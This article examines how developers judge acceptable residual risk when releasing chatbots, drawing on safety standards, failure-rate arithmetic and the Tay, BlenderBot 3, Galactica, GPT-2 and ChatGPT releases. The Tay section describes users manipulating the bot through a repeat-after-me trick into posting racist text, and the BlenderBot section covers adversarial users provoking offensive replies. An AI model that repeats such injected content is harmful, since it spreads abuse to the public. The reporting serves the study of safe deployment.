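# Acceptable residual risk in releasing conversational AI to the public

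## What residual risk is and how it can be judged acceptable

Residual risk is the potential for harm that remains after a developer has applied safeguards. Conversational AI is software that answers people in ordinary language, from general chatbots such as ChatGPT to narrower systems that advise customers or patients on one subject. Before releasing such a system to the public, a developer tests it and adds safeguards, such as training it to decline dangerous requests, filtering its answers and displaying a warning. These measures make harm less likely, but a chatbot that has passed every test its developer ran can still confidently state a wrong drug dose or encourage a user's suicidal thoughts.

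The idea of acceptable residual risk is much older than chatbots. Aircraft, power stations, gas boilers and playgrounds all hurt people occasionally. Their regulators accept some risk, and ask how much may remain, who may decide that, and what the maker must check first. Chatbots are a harder case in at least one respect, because the same product serves a student checking an essay and a person in crisis, and the developer cannot know in advance which of them will be using it.

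### Hazard, risk and safeguard

The most general vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people drafting safety standards of any kind. ISO/IEC confirmed it in July 2025. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The probability depends on how many people are exposed to the hazard, how often something then goes wrong, and how far they can avoid or limit the damage. For example, water on a staircase is a hazard, and the risk depends on who uses the stairs, how often they slip and how badly they fall. A chatbot's ability to produce a fluent, false answer about medicines is also a hazard. Its risk depends on how many people ask, how often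 the answer is wrong, and how often somebody notices the error before acting on it.

ISO/IEC rank safeguards, which they call risk reduction measures, with safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. They use this order because experience shows that even good guards fail and people ignore instructions. They do not allow information to replace the other two. Applied to chatbots, the ranking would put the model's own trained behaviour first, filters around it second, and the small print about possible mistakes last.

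Residual risk is the risk that remains after these risk reduction measures are in place. If it is still too high, the developer repeats the process. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. They say it is a misunderstanding to think "safe" means protected from all hazards, and they advise writers to avoid the word where possible, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". They treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, and define tolerable risk as the level of risk that society accepts in a given context, based on its current values.

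The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines residual risk in nearly the same way, but it defines risk tolerance from the organisation's point of view. In NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Organisations should follow the law and the norms of their sector, and define a reasonable tolerance themselves where no guidelines exist. A general chatbot, unlike a hospital device, hardly has a sector with norms, so in practice this comes close to leaving the decision with the developer. NIST does say that development and deployment should stop where severe harms are actually occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until the risk can be managed. It also counts more things as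 harm than Guide 51 does, including harm to groups, communities and society. The text may change, since NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is under revision following the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

Two claims recur in arguments over chatbots that have harmed someone. One is that demanding perfection is unfair to developers. ISO/IEC Guide 51 points out that all products carry some hazard, and NIST warns that trying to eliminate negative risk can be counterproductive because it takes effort away from the worst risks. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the US Governors Highway Safety Association, made a similar complaint about driverless cars in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, saying that people expected them "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills. The other claim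 is that a developer must test before launch for basic foreseeable harms, meaning those a competent developer could have anticipated from known uses, misuses or past failures. Guide 51 supports this too. It asks suppliers to consider misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour, including that of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Suppliers may object that customers are not using the product as intended, an objection Guide 51 anticipates, but designers should still plan for predictable behaviour.

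### Four kinds of acceptance criterion

A risk acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether to take a residual risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews how established risk management fits the most capable general-purpose models. It places the choice of criteria in the planning stage, before any measurement. A developer who chooses the rule after seeing the results can pick one that the product already meets.

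Whether a residual risk is acceptable depends on politics as well as engineering. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022) lists factors including the extent of the possible damage, the benefit, the cost, and whether people take the risk voluntarily. Its example is nuclear power in Germany, which had enormous potential for damage and a large benefit. Parliamentary majorities decided how to weigh the two until accidents changed public opinion, and policy followed.

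The simplest criterion is an absolute limit. In US aviation, Ziosi and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out the argument for such limits: every individual has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, so a risk above the limit is unacceptable whatever the benefits. HSE also gives the objection that these limits push regulators towards worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality. Absolute limits are harder to apply to chatbots because they require an estimate of risk. Instead of stating likelihood and severity, developers of the most capable models mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which their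 policies require stronger safeguards.

British safety law mainly uses a different rule, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The legal test dates from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. A mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people clearly would not. The test deliberately favours safety, so the owner may have to take a precaution even if it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

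Inspectors rarely do this calculation. They usually compare what an employer does with recognised good practice, which HSE has agreed in discussion with employers, unions and others. If a technology is too new for recognised good practice to cover it, the employer follows whatever good practice exists and then works out from first principles whether it is reasonable to do more. HSE also says that a strict precaution does not become the legal standard merely because a few firms have adopted it. By the same reasoning, one company's release of an unusually careful chatbot would not by itself make other companies' chatbots unacceptable.

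While ALARP is used to judge whether the next safeguard is worth adding, a third kind of criterion weighs the benefit of the whole activity against its whole risk. HSE gives the example of electricity, which kills a number of people in Britain every year, at an individual risk of around one in a million, but saves many more by lighting and heating homes and running life-support machines. The equivalent case for a chatbot would count the people who got useful help as well as those it harmed. It would also count over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request because the safeguards are too broad, as a loss. HSE's reservation about balancing costs and benefits is that a large enough benefit could justify any risk. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works badly when uncertainty is high or harms can't be quantified, and both problems are common with chatbots.

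The last kind of criterion compares a new system with what people already use. For example, a principle in European transport regulation says that a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The best current data come from driverless taxis. Waymo, which runs them in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. These are the company's own figures. To estimate the human rate, Waymo starts with police records for the same cities, leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive, and raises the rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police.

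An independent analysis supports the same conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and crashes too minor for an ordinary driver to have reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They had 68% fewer reportable crashes overall, but the reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, on a small sample, the rate was 4% higher than the human one. The researchers could make this comparison only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their mileage.

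Waymo's residual risk is acceptable by this criterion, even though it amounts to roughly 180 injury crashes (0.67 multiplied by 271.3), regardless of fault. Chatbots have no such obvious baseline. The alternative to asking a chatbot about chest pain might be a doctor, a search engine, a worried relative or nothing. NIST notes that AI systems carry out tasks differently from people, which makes a human baseline hard to construct. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release only has to be about as risky as the last, total risk can rise over many releases even if no single increase looks unacceptable.

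Regulators can combine the criteria, as HSE does in a triangle with three regions. At the top, risks are unacceptable almost regardless of benefit. The guideline limit for members of the public is a one in 10,000 chance of death per year. At the bottom, below about one in a million per year, HSE would not usually ask for further reductions in risk. In between, people may tolerate a risk for the sake of a benefit, provided that it is as low as reasonably practicable and is reviewed periodically.

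HSE does not treat its own numbers as final. In the late 1990s, the annual risk of death from gas in Britain was about one in 1.5 million, which was within the lowest region. HSE still enforced the rules firmly because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at much greater risk than the average. A chatbot's average risk would be misleading in the same way, since it would spread the danger to a few vulnerable users across all users.

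### A risk people accept and a risk that is acceptable

*Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent attempt to define what "acceptable" should mean for AI, but it covers autonomous robots that keep learning after release. It leaves systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to future work, so applying its conditions to conversational AI extends the argument.

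They argue that alignment, the effort to keep a system's behaviour in line with human values, can never be complete. Whoever chooses the values will leave out somebody's view, values conflict and change, and nobody can encode all of their exceptions. Some incidents will therefore happen, but that does not mean people should put up with them. Even a closely aligned system may leave a risk that nobody should take, though the usual aim of making a system as aligned as possible assumes that closer alignment is always more acceptable.

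Van Lier and colleagues use a playground as a comparison. Children will fall off things, so the builder limits the height, softens the ground and removes sharp edges. But the builder cannot call the playground safe just because most falls are minor. Parents would also want to know how often children fall, which of them get hurt, and whether a further precaution would have been reasonable. Van Lier and colleagues use this example to derive three conditions for accepting a residual risk.

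To be acceptable, residual risk must be limited, taking into account its likelihood and severity, the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, how long the effects last, whether they can be reversed, and whether small harms add up. A frequent failure may be tolerable if it is contained and easy to repair, but a catastrophic one is not acceptable just because it is unlikely. The risk must also be justified in public, with attention to who bears it, who had the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress. Finally, the judgment must stay open to revision. For example, hotter summers have begun to make playground equipment a burn hazard, which no inspection could have found when the weather was cooler. ISO/IEC call for a similar review when knowledge or technology changes.

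The second condition rests on a distinction from the philosophy of technology between social acceptance and ethical acceptability. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, observed that policymakers tend to look at whether people accept a technology, and argued that this can miss what is ethically important about its risks. Van Lier and colleagues explain that people may accept something because they lack information or have no realistic alternative. A chatbot with a vast number of users has social acceptance, but whether its residual risk is ethically acceptable depends partly on whether a lonely teenager or a patient who cannot afford a doctor could weigh that risk. Guide 51 refers to what society accepts, which is closer to social acceptance, although its mention of society's "values" leaves some room for ethical acceptability.

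The three conditions contain no numbers, so they are more useful for identifying a bad justification than for settling a close case. The requirement to reduce risk "as far as reasonably possible" resembles ALARP without the test of gross disproportion, and van Lier and colleagues leave open who would oversee the process. They observe that neither NIST nor Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which requires residual risk in high-risk systems to be acceptable, fully explains what makes it acceptable. Their own answer is largely a procedure in which experts first decide whether a robot suits a given setting, an organisation such as a hospital or museum then tries it under supervision, and people take it home only afterwards. By contrast, a chatbot that anyone can open on a phone is in private use from the day it is released.

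### Expected failures and clean test results

Whichever criterion a developer picks, two short calculations show how many failures a given rate would produce in a public release and how much a successful test can prove.

Take a chatbot with 100 million weekly users. Suppose that one user in a thousand has a risky conversation in a given week, about suicide for example, and that the chatbot fails in one of every hundred such conversations. All of these numbers are invented. The expected number of failures is the product of the three:

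100,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1,000 failures a week

A developer could say that this system handles 99% of risky conversations properly, a critic could say that it fails a thousand people a week, and both would be right. If the developer cuts the failure rate to one in a thousand, the expected number of people failed drops to 100 a week. If the number of users then grows tenfold, that number returns to 1,000, even though the product hasn't changed. A limit on the failure rate is therefore a different criterion from a limit on the number of people affected, and growth alone can push a system past the second limit.

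Not every failure harms someone, so to estimate harm the developer would need a fourth number, the share of failures after which somebody is hurt. That is the hardest of the four to observe. Safeguards can also block harmless conversations. Suppose a broader safeguard halved the original thousand failures but also wrongly turned away 1% of the users who had no risky conversation. It would prevent 500 failures a week but add about a million refusals. These figures are invented, like the others, but they show why over-refusal should be counted alongside failures.

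The same system looks harmless at small scale. In a pilot with 10,000 users and the original rates, the developer should expect ten risky conversations a week and one failure every ten weeks, so a first month without a failure would be very weak evidence that the system is safe.

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate when testing has found no failures. If the system fails with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%, because any higher failure rate would make a run without failures even less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

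Suppose a developer runs 300 test conversations about suicide and finds no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/300, or 1%, which is the failure rate of the invented chatbot above. That chatbot could therefore pass the test and still fail a thousand times a week. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the developer would need 30,000 conversations without a failure, and even then could not rule out ten failures a week.

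The hardest assumption to meet here is that the test cases are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one case than to 300. The bound also holds only for conversations like those in the test, so it does not apply to real users who talk for longer or push the system harder.

According to Waymo's data, its driverless cars had no serious-injury crashes over 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles or 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. The rule gives upper bounds of 3/67.1, or about 0.04 crashes per million miles, for Los Angeles and 3/8.6, or about 0.35, for Atlanta. The human benchmarks are 0.15 in Los Angeles and 0.22 in Atlanta. The Los Angeles record therefore rules out a crash rate as high as the human one, but the Atlanta record does not, because drivers at the human rate would cover 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash about 15% of the time.

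## Tay and BlenderBot 3: one chatbot withdrawn within a day, one kept online

Microsoft tested its chatbot Tay before releasing it in March 2016, but withdrew it within a day. Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 and kept it online after it gave offensive answers in its first weekend. Both systems were primitive compared with current chatbots, so their failure rates are only of historical interest. But both companies publicly explained their decisions, and Meta later released enough data to check its explanation.

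### Tay and the attack Microsoft missed

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit launched Tay, a chatbot designed to sound like a 19-year-old American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It replied to people who tweeted at it, and Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Some users fed it racist and sexist material. The simplest method was to tell Tay to repeat a sentence, which it then did in public. Tay also wrote offensive replies without being told what to say. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied, "It was made up". Microsoft began deleting the worst tweets and suspended the account about 16 hours after launch, by which time Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times.

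In its first statement, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", as eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported. Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, published an apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), which Vanian covered in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). Lee wrote that Microsoft already ran XiaoIce, a chatbot with some 40 million users in China, and wanted to know whether something similar would work in a very different culture. He said the team had built filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions, and had opened it to more people only once it was comfortable with the results. The team had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this particular attack.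 Lee took responsibility for the oversight but did not say what the vulnerability was.

The behaviour behind the attack was ordinary for Twitter, though perhaps nobody could have foreseen the attack's exact form. Motherboard criticised Microsoft for apparently missing that the site is often a hub for abusive language. The team had clearly thought about provocation, since Tay gave canned answers on some inflammatory subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014. But a list of forbidden subjects does little to restrain a bot that repeats whatever users type.

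A tester could have exposed that weakness by typing one slur. This would have made a good launch-blocking test, one whose failure stops a release. Outsiders don't know whether Microsoft's engineers built in the repeating behaviour or Tay picked it up from users. If Tay picked it up, the trick might not have worked before launch, which counts in Microsoft's favour. Even so, a company that invites the public to teach its chatbot should test what happens when people teach it something vile.

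Like any run of clean tests, XiaoIce's record was evidence only about conversations of the same kind, and Tay's were different. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a newspaper account of millions of young Chinese messaging XiaoIce on their phones, often after a broken heart or a lost job. People confiding in a chatbot have little reason to sabotage it, and China's censorship gave XiaoIce's users another reason to be careful. Tay's replies were public, so anyone who made it say something outrageous could show everybody the result.

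### BlenderBot 3 and its warnings

By the time Meta released BlenderBot 3, researchers had named this type of failure after Tay. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) used the term "Instigator (Tay) effect" for cases in which a chatbot itself generates harmful content, and cited an estimate that between 5% and 30% of what users say to such systems is abusive. Several of them worked at Facebook, as Meta was then called, so Meta had reason to expect hostile users.

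BlenderBot 3, which went online on 5 August 2022, could search the internet and remember what a user had told it. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) described its tests and safeguards in their technical report, *BlenderBot 3*, in far more detail than Microsoft had offered for Tay. They first tested the model without filters on an automated set of prompts. At least one of three detection tools flagged 1.1% of its replies to safe messages, but 27.8% of its replies to unsafe messages written to provoke it. The original BlenderBot had done better on the unsafe messages, with 16.1% of its replies flagged.

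Meta added two filters to the public version, a classifier (a second model trained to recognise unsafe text) and a list of keywords. They screened both the user's message and the bot's reply, and if either looked unsafe, the system changed the subject. It had prewritten answers for messages about self-harm and some medical topics. Meta planned to collect conversations, filter out the trolls and retrain the model in large batches, rather than retrain it while people were talking to it. It also used advertisements to attract a small number of people to a trial. They flagged about 15 of the large model's 9,197 messages (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate.

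Only adults in the United States could use the demonstration. They had to tick a box saying they understood the bot was for research and entertainment and was "likely to make untrue or offensive statements", wording that Inverse reported. They also promised not to provoke such statements on purpose.

The warning proved accurate. On the Monday after the launch, Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that the bot had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. In *It didn't take long for Meta's new chatbot to say something offensive*, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, told CNN Business that people should not take such systems seriously because they "don't understand the world that they're talking about". Meta kept the demonstration running. Fortune (2022) noted that the company had been clear from the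 start about the bot's mistakes.

### What the flags counted

Joelle Pineau, who ran fundamental AI research at Meta, responded to the criticism in an update to the launch announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She reported that users had flagged 0.11% of the bot's 260,000 messages as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. The 0.11% amounts to nearly 290 messages in about three days.

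The low flag rate is good evidence that BlenderBot 3 was not behaving as Tay had at its worst. Most users were not reporting a stream of abuse, and the press screenshots misrepresented the typical conversation because they showed the worst replies. Meta was entitled to point this out. But the flag rate measures only how often users chose to flag a reply, and only a quarter of participants had given any feedback.

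For *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (2023), Meta researchers Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues watched 40 people use the chatbot and interviewed them afterwards. They found that people might not give feedback because it meant breaking off the conversation and thinking about something else. One participant said, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it", and would not evaluate the chat until it was over.

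A larger study, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), measured how much the flags missed. It analysed about 2.76 million bot messages from the launch to mid-November 2022. Three paid raters judged each message in a sample, and the majority decided. The researchers classed conversations as "adversarial" if Meta's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages, and as "standard" otherwise. They acknowledge that the 5% threshold is fairly arbitrary.

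| Share of bot messages that were inappropriate | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to users' flags | 0.099% | 0.104% | 0.10% |
| According to paid raters | 0.59% | 2.4% | 1.1% |

The raters found about eleven times as many inappropriate messages as users had flagged. If their sample was representative, the bot sent roughly 30,000 such messages in those months, or one for every seven or eight conversations. Raters found them four times as often in adversarial conversations as in the other kind, but users flagged almost the same share in both. People who are trying to make a chatbot say something offensive have little reason to report it when it does.

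Users' flags were also an unreliable sign that a message was inappropriate, since raters judged 45.8% of the flagged messages to be good replies. Some of this was disagreement about taste, and the raters could be wrong too. But Meta could not have corrected the published rate just by multiplying it by eleven, because users and raters were partly objecting to different messages.

A flag rate on its own can fail to show that users have become more hostile. According to Xu and colleagues, the people in the trial before launch were much less hostile than the crowd that arrived after the news coverage, and triggered the safety classifier less. Yet the rate of flags for inappropriate messages fell from 0.16% in the trial to 0.11% in the first days of the public demonstration. The trial had only about 15 flags, so the fall could easily be chance.

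False answers are harder still to count this way, because a user who believes one will not flag it. An average also gives a mildly rude joke the same weight as an antisemitic slur. Meta AI named no rate at which it would have taken BlenderBot 3 offline. It described 0.16% as a gap to narrow on the way to "an ideal 0.0 percent", which is an aspiration rather than a risk acceptance criterion. With such a criterion, Meta would have known before launch whether 0.11% was good enough.

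### The research defence

Meta AI defended keeping the bot online by arguing that researchers cannot predict or simulate every conversation in a laboratory, and that paid testers do not represent the diversity of the public. This argument did not depend on the rate being low. Meta considered the demonstration part of the research and said it would share the conversations so that others could build safer systems. Pineau called the offensive replies "painful" but said public demonstrations were important for closing the gap between research systems and products. Lee had made a similar argument in the apology for Tay, writing that developers cannot fully predict misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public.

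The results give this argument some support. Xu and colleagues used the public conversations to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. On a sample of 213 conversations, raters judged 94.4% of its replies good, against 85.3% for the old model, and the share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. This was an easy test, because the researchers had picked conversations with nothing unsafe in them. But in experiments with a smaller model, training on the public data raised the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations from 64% to over 99%. Meta also published the conversations, as it had promised.

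This does not show that the demonstration had to be so large. Dinan and colleagues had considered almost exactly this case, a research team putting a chatbot on a website. They suggested safeguards including a password, an age limit, a cap on the number of users and the power to revoke access if a new harm appeared. Shuster and colleagues say they followed this framework, and they did restrict the demonstration to consenting adults. But it had collected 70,000 conversations by the first Monday. If Meta had capped the number of users early on, as a simple staged release, raters could have checked a sample of conversations before more people arrived and discovered that the flags were missing most of the problem.

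Meta's trial may have been peaceful because it was small and nobody had written about it, and a capped demonstration might have attracted too few trolls to learn from. This is a fair objection about realism but a weaker one about safety, since a company can also pay people to attack its chatbot before opening it to everyone.

Meta's next demonstration, Galactica, lasted three days. The language model was trained on material including 48 million scientific papers, and Meta withdrew the public version on 17 November 2022 after critics showed it writing plausible but false science, as VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model launched two weeks before* recounts. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* quoted a tweet in which Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually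 misusing it. Happy?" Pineau later told VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project, never meant for writing papers, and that Meta had "probably misjudged" expectations. But LeCun had given users reason to expect that it would write them. On launch day he tweeted that it would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything", according to a report quoted in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022).

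### Exposure, warnings and withdrawal

Anyone on Twitter could see Tay's replies, including people who had never spoken to it or agreed to see them. BlenderBot 3 spoke to one consenting adult at a time, which made the case for leaving it online much stronger. But those users could not consent on behalf of the groups that the bot stereotyped, or the wider audience that saw its replies in screenshots.

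Meta also described its product to users far more honestly than Microsoft had. While Tay's website invited people to make the bot smarter, BlenderBot 3's told them to expect falsehoods and insults, and kept a banner about the bot's faults on the screen throughout the conversation. But ISO/IEC rank information for the user last among safeguards, and users can disregard it. Every BlenderBot 3 user had promised not to provoke the bot, yet about 60,000 of the 227,000 conversations that Xu and colleagues analysed counted as adversarial.

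Withdrawing a chatbot also does not always end the problems it causes. Microsoft could delete Tay's tweets but not other people's copies of them. A week after the launch, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Tay got stuck in a loop, tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" into the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, and Microsoft took it down again. Tay's successor, Zo, launched that December on a single messaging app.

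Meta could have closed the BlenderBot 3 website at any time, but it could not recall copies of the model it had already released. It had published the smaller versions for anyone to download and offered the largest to researchers on request. Similarly, after Meta disabled the Galactica demonstration, the model's code was still available for anyone to use, as Snoswell and Burgess (2022) pointed out in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*.

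## OpenAI and Microsoft: staged release from GPT-2 to Bing Chat

In 2019, three years before BlenderBot 3, the San Francisco AI laboratory OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 for anyone to download. OpenAI could not recall downloaded copies, so it released four sizes of the model over nine months, smallest first, and looked for signs of trouble before releasing each larger one. This was a staged release, which expands the group of users, or the system's capability or autonomy, in stages with a check between them. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft later took a similar approach to releasing chatbots, but they kept the models on their own computers so that they could change or withdraw them.

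### GPT-2, smallest first

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It was not a chatbot, but it could continue whatever opening a person typed, sometimes for several convincing paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it was withholding the full version because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, impersonate others, or fill social media with abuse and spam. The company said it was not sure the decision was right. Other laboratories could build something similar, but OpenAI hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

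Between stages, OpenAI monitored how people used the models it had already released and let outside researchers study the larger ones under a legal agreement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure and its results. Model sizes are given in parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns during training.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI had to go on |
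|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Its own tests and a list of feared misuses |
| May | 355 million | Less talk of misuse online; many other groups able to train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | Early results from partners; talks with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Text only slightly more credible than the previous size's; a detector with about 95% accuracy; no strong evidence of misuse |

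Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether people found news stories written by GPT-2 credible. Their first study used only the best stories from each batch. Readers found those from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, close to their rating of real New York Times articles. In a second study, without human selection, the three versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of ten for credibility, from smallest to largest. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

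OpenAI treated the small final rise in credibility, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the largest model. That figure measures only the increase over the model OpenAI had already released. Credibility rose more, by 0.65 points, between the 355-million-parameter and 774-million-parameter versions, and OpenAI had published the latter in August while saying that the research on credibility made it "generally more cautious".

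Detection got harder as the models grew. A simple program for telling GPT-2's writing from human writing was right 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest. OpenAI then built a better detector, with about 95% accuracy on the largest version. But it had said in August that a detector would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy in real use. If a 95% accurate detector misjudged human and machine writing at the same rate, it would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million posts written by people. OpenAI acknowledged in November that its detector was not good enough to use alone but released the model anyway, so the detection results informed OpenAI but were not a condition of release.

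OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found some people discussing misuse, but few seemed to have the skill for it, and it found no working tools. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method could not detect governments or sophisticated criminals. Meanwhile, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for each. So the model was capable of the misuse OpenAI feared, although nobody had caught anyone using it that way.

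In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to release the full model, but it did not say what finding or how much misuse would be enough. By November other developers had published larger models. OpenAI released the full model partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release, a reason that would apply whatever the checks found. How long the staged release could delay access to such a model also depended on other people's restraint. A student in Munich decided against publishing a copy of GPT-2 after talking to researchers, but a group at Brown University published one, partly to show that the model could be replicated.

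### Hype and lost access

Many language researchers disliked the decision from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summed up their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists before letting academics examine it, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. VentureBeat pointed out that other researchers could not fully verify or replicate the results. EFF wanted academics to have the full model, and dismissed OpenAI's list of dangers as nothing like a rigorous risk assessment.

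EFF also criticized the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. Under that practice, a researcher who finds a software flaw keeps it secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. Nobody could issue a fix for believable fake news, and OpenAI had given no date for releasing the model.

The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that AI researchers have to consider how people might misuse what they publish. OpenAI later addressed some of the criticism by giving four research organisations access and deciding on a sequence of releases. But these four were a small part of the research community, and OpenAI had chosen them and negotiated an agreement with each. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, partly so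 that auditors would not fear losing it for publishing unflattering results.

The lack of visible misuse did not settle the argument, because one would expect it whether GPT-2 had been harmless all along or the delay had worked.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI changed its release method with GPT-3 in June 2020. It let developers and researchers use the model through an API, an online interface that sends text to the model on OpenAI's computers and returns the reply. OpenAI could now see how people used the model, limit how much they used it and cut off anyone who abused it. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes starting with a private trial, piloting unfamiliar uses with a few customers, and reviewing safety incidents afterwards.

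OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. The argument for it is that developers and society can learn some things about an AI system only from real use, so it is safer to release a series of gradually stronger systems than to perfect one in private.

GPT-3 provided some evidence for this. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but the hundreds of people it stopped were attempting a much wider range of abuses, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's replies because it thought propagandists would want long articles. A small pilot then showed that the cap had little effect on how often people broke the rules. This is the best example in OpenAI's account because it comes from a test of a particular safeguard. However, OpenAI published no incident figures, so outsiders could not tell how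 common any of the abuses were.

In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI says that it works hard "to prevent foreseeable risks before deployment" but that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". On this view, a developer should still test for foreseeable harms before release, and rely on real use to find those that nobody anticipated.

By 2025 OpenAI was more critical of its early caution. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power, and says that if AI improves continuously, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". That condition matters because lessons from one system are of little use when the next behaves very differently. The contrast with GPT-2 also seems overstated, since OpenAI released that model in stages and studied each one. The main change was that OpenAI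 held a model back in 2019 while it gathered evidence, and later released models partly to gather evidence.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" and called it the latest step in iterative deployment (OpenAI, 2022). The announcement listed the chatbot's known faults, including plausible but wrong answers and occasional compliance with harmful requests. OpenAI asked users to report problems, especially harmful replies in ordinary conversations, and offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits.

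Calling ChatGPT a "preview" did not limit how many people could use it. According to an Atlantic account that Willison (2023) quoted, the launch was so low-key that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened. Employees who knew bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people used it within five days. An estimate of expected failures based on even the highest guess would therefore have been at least ten times too low.

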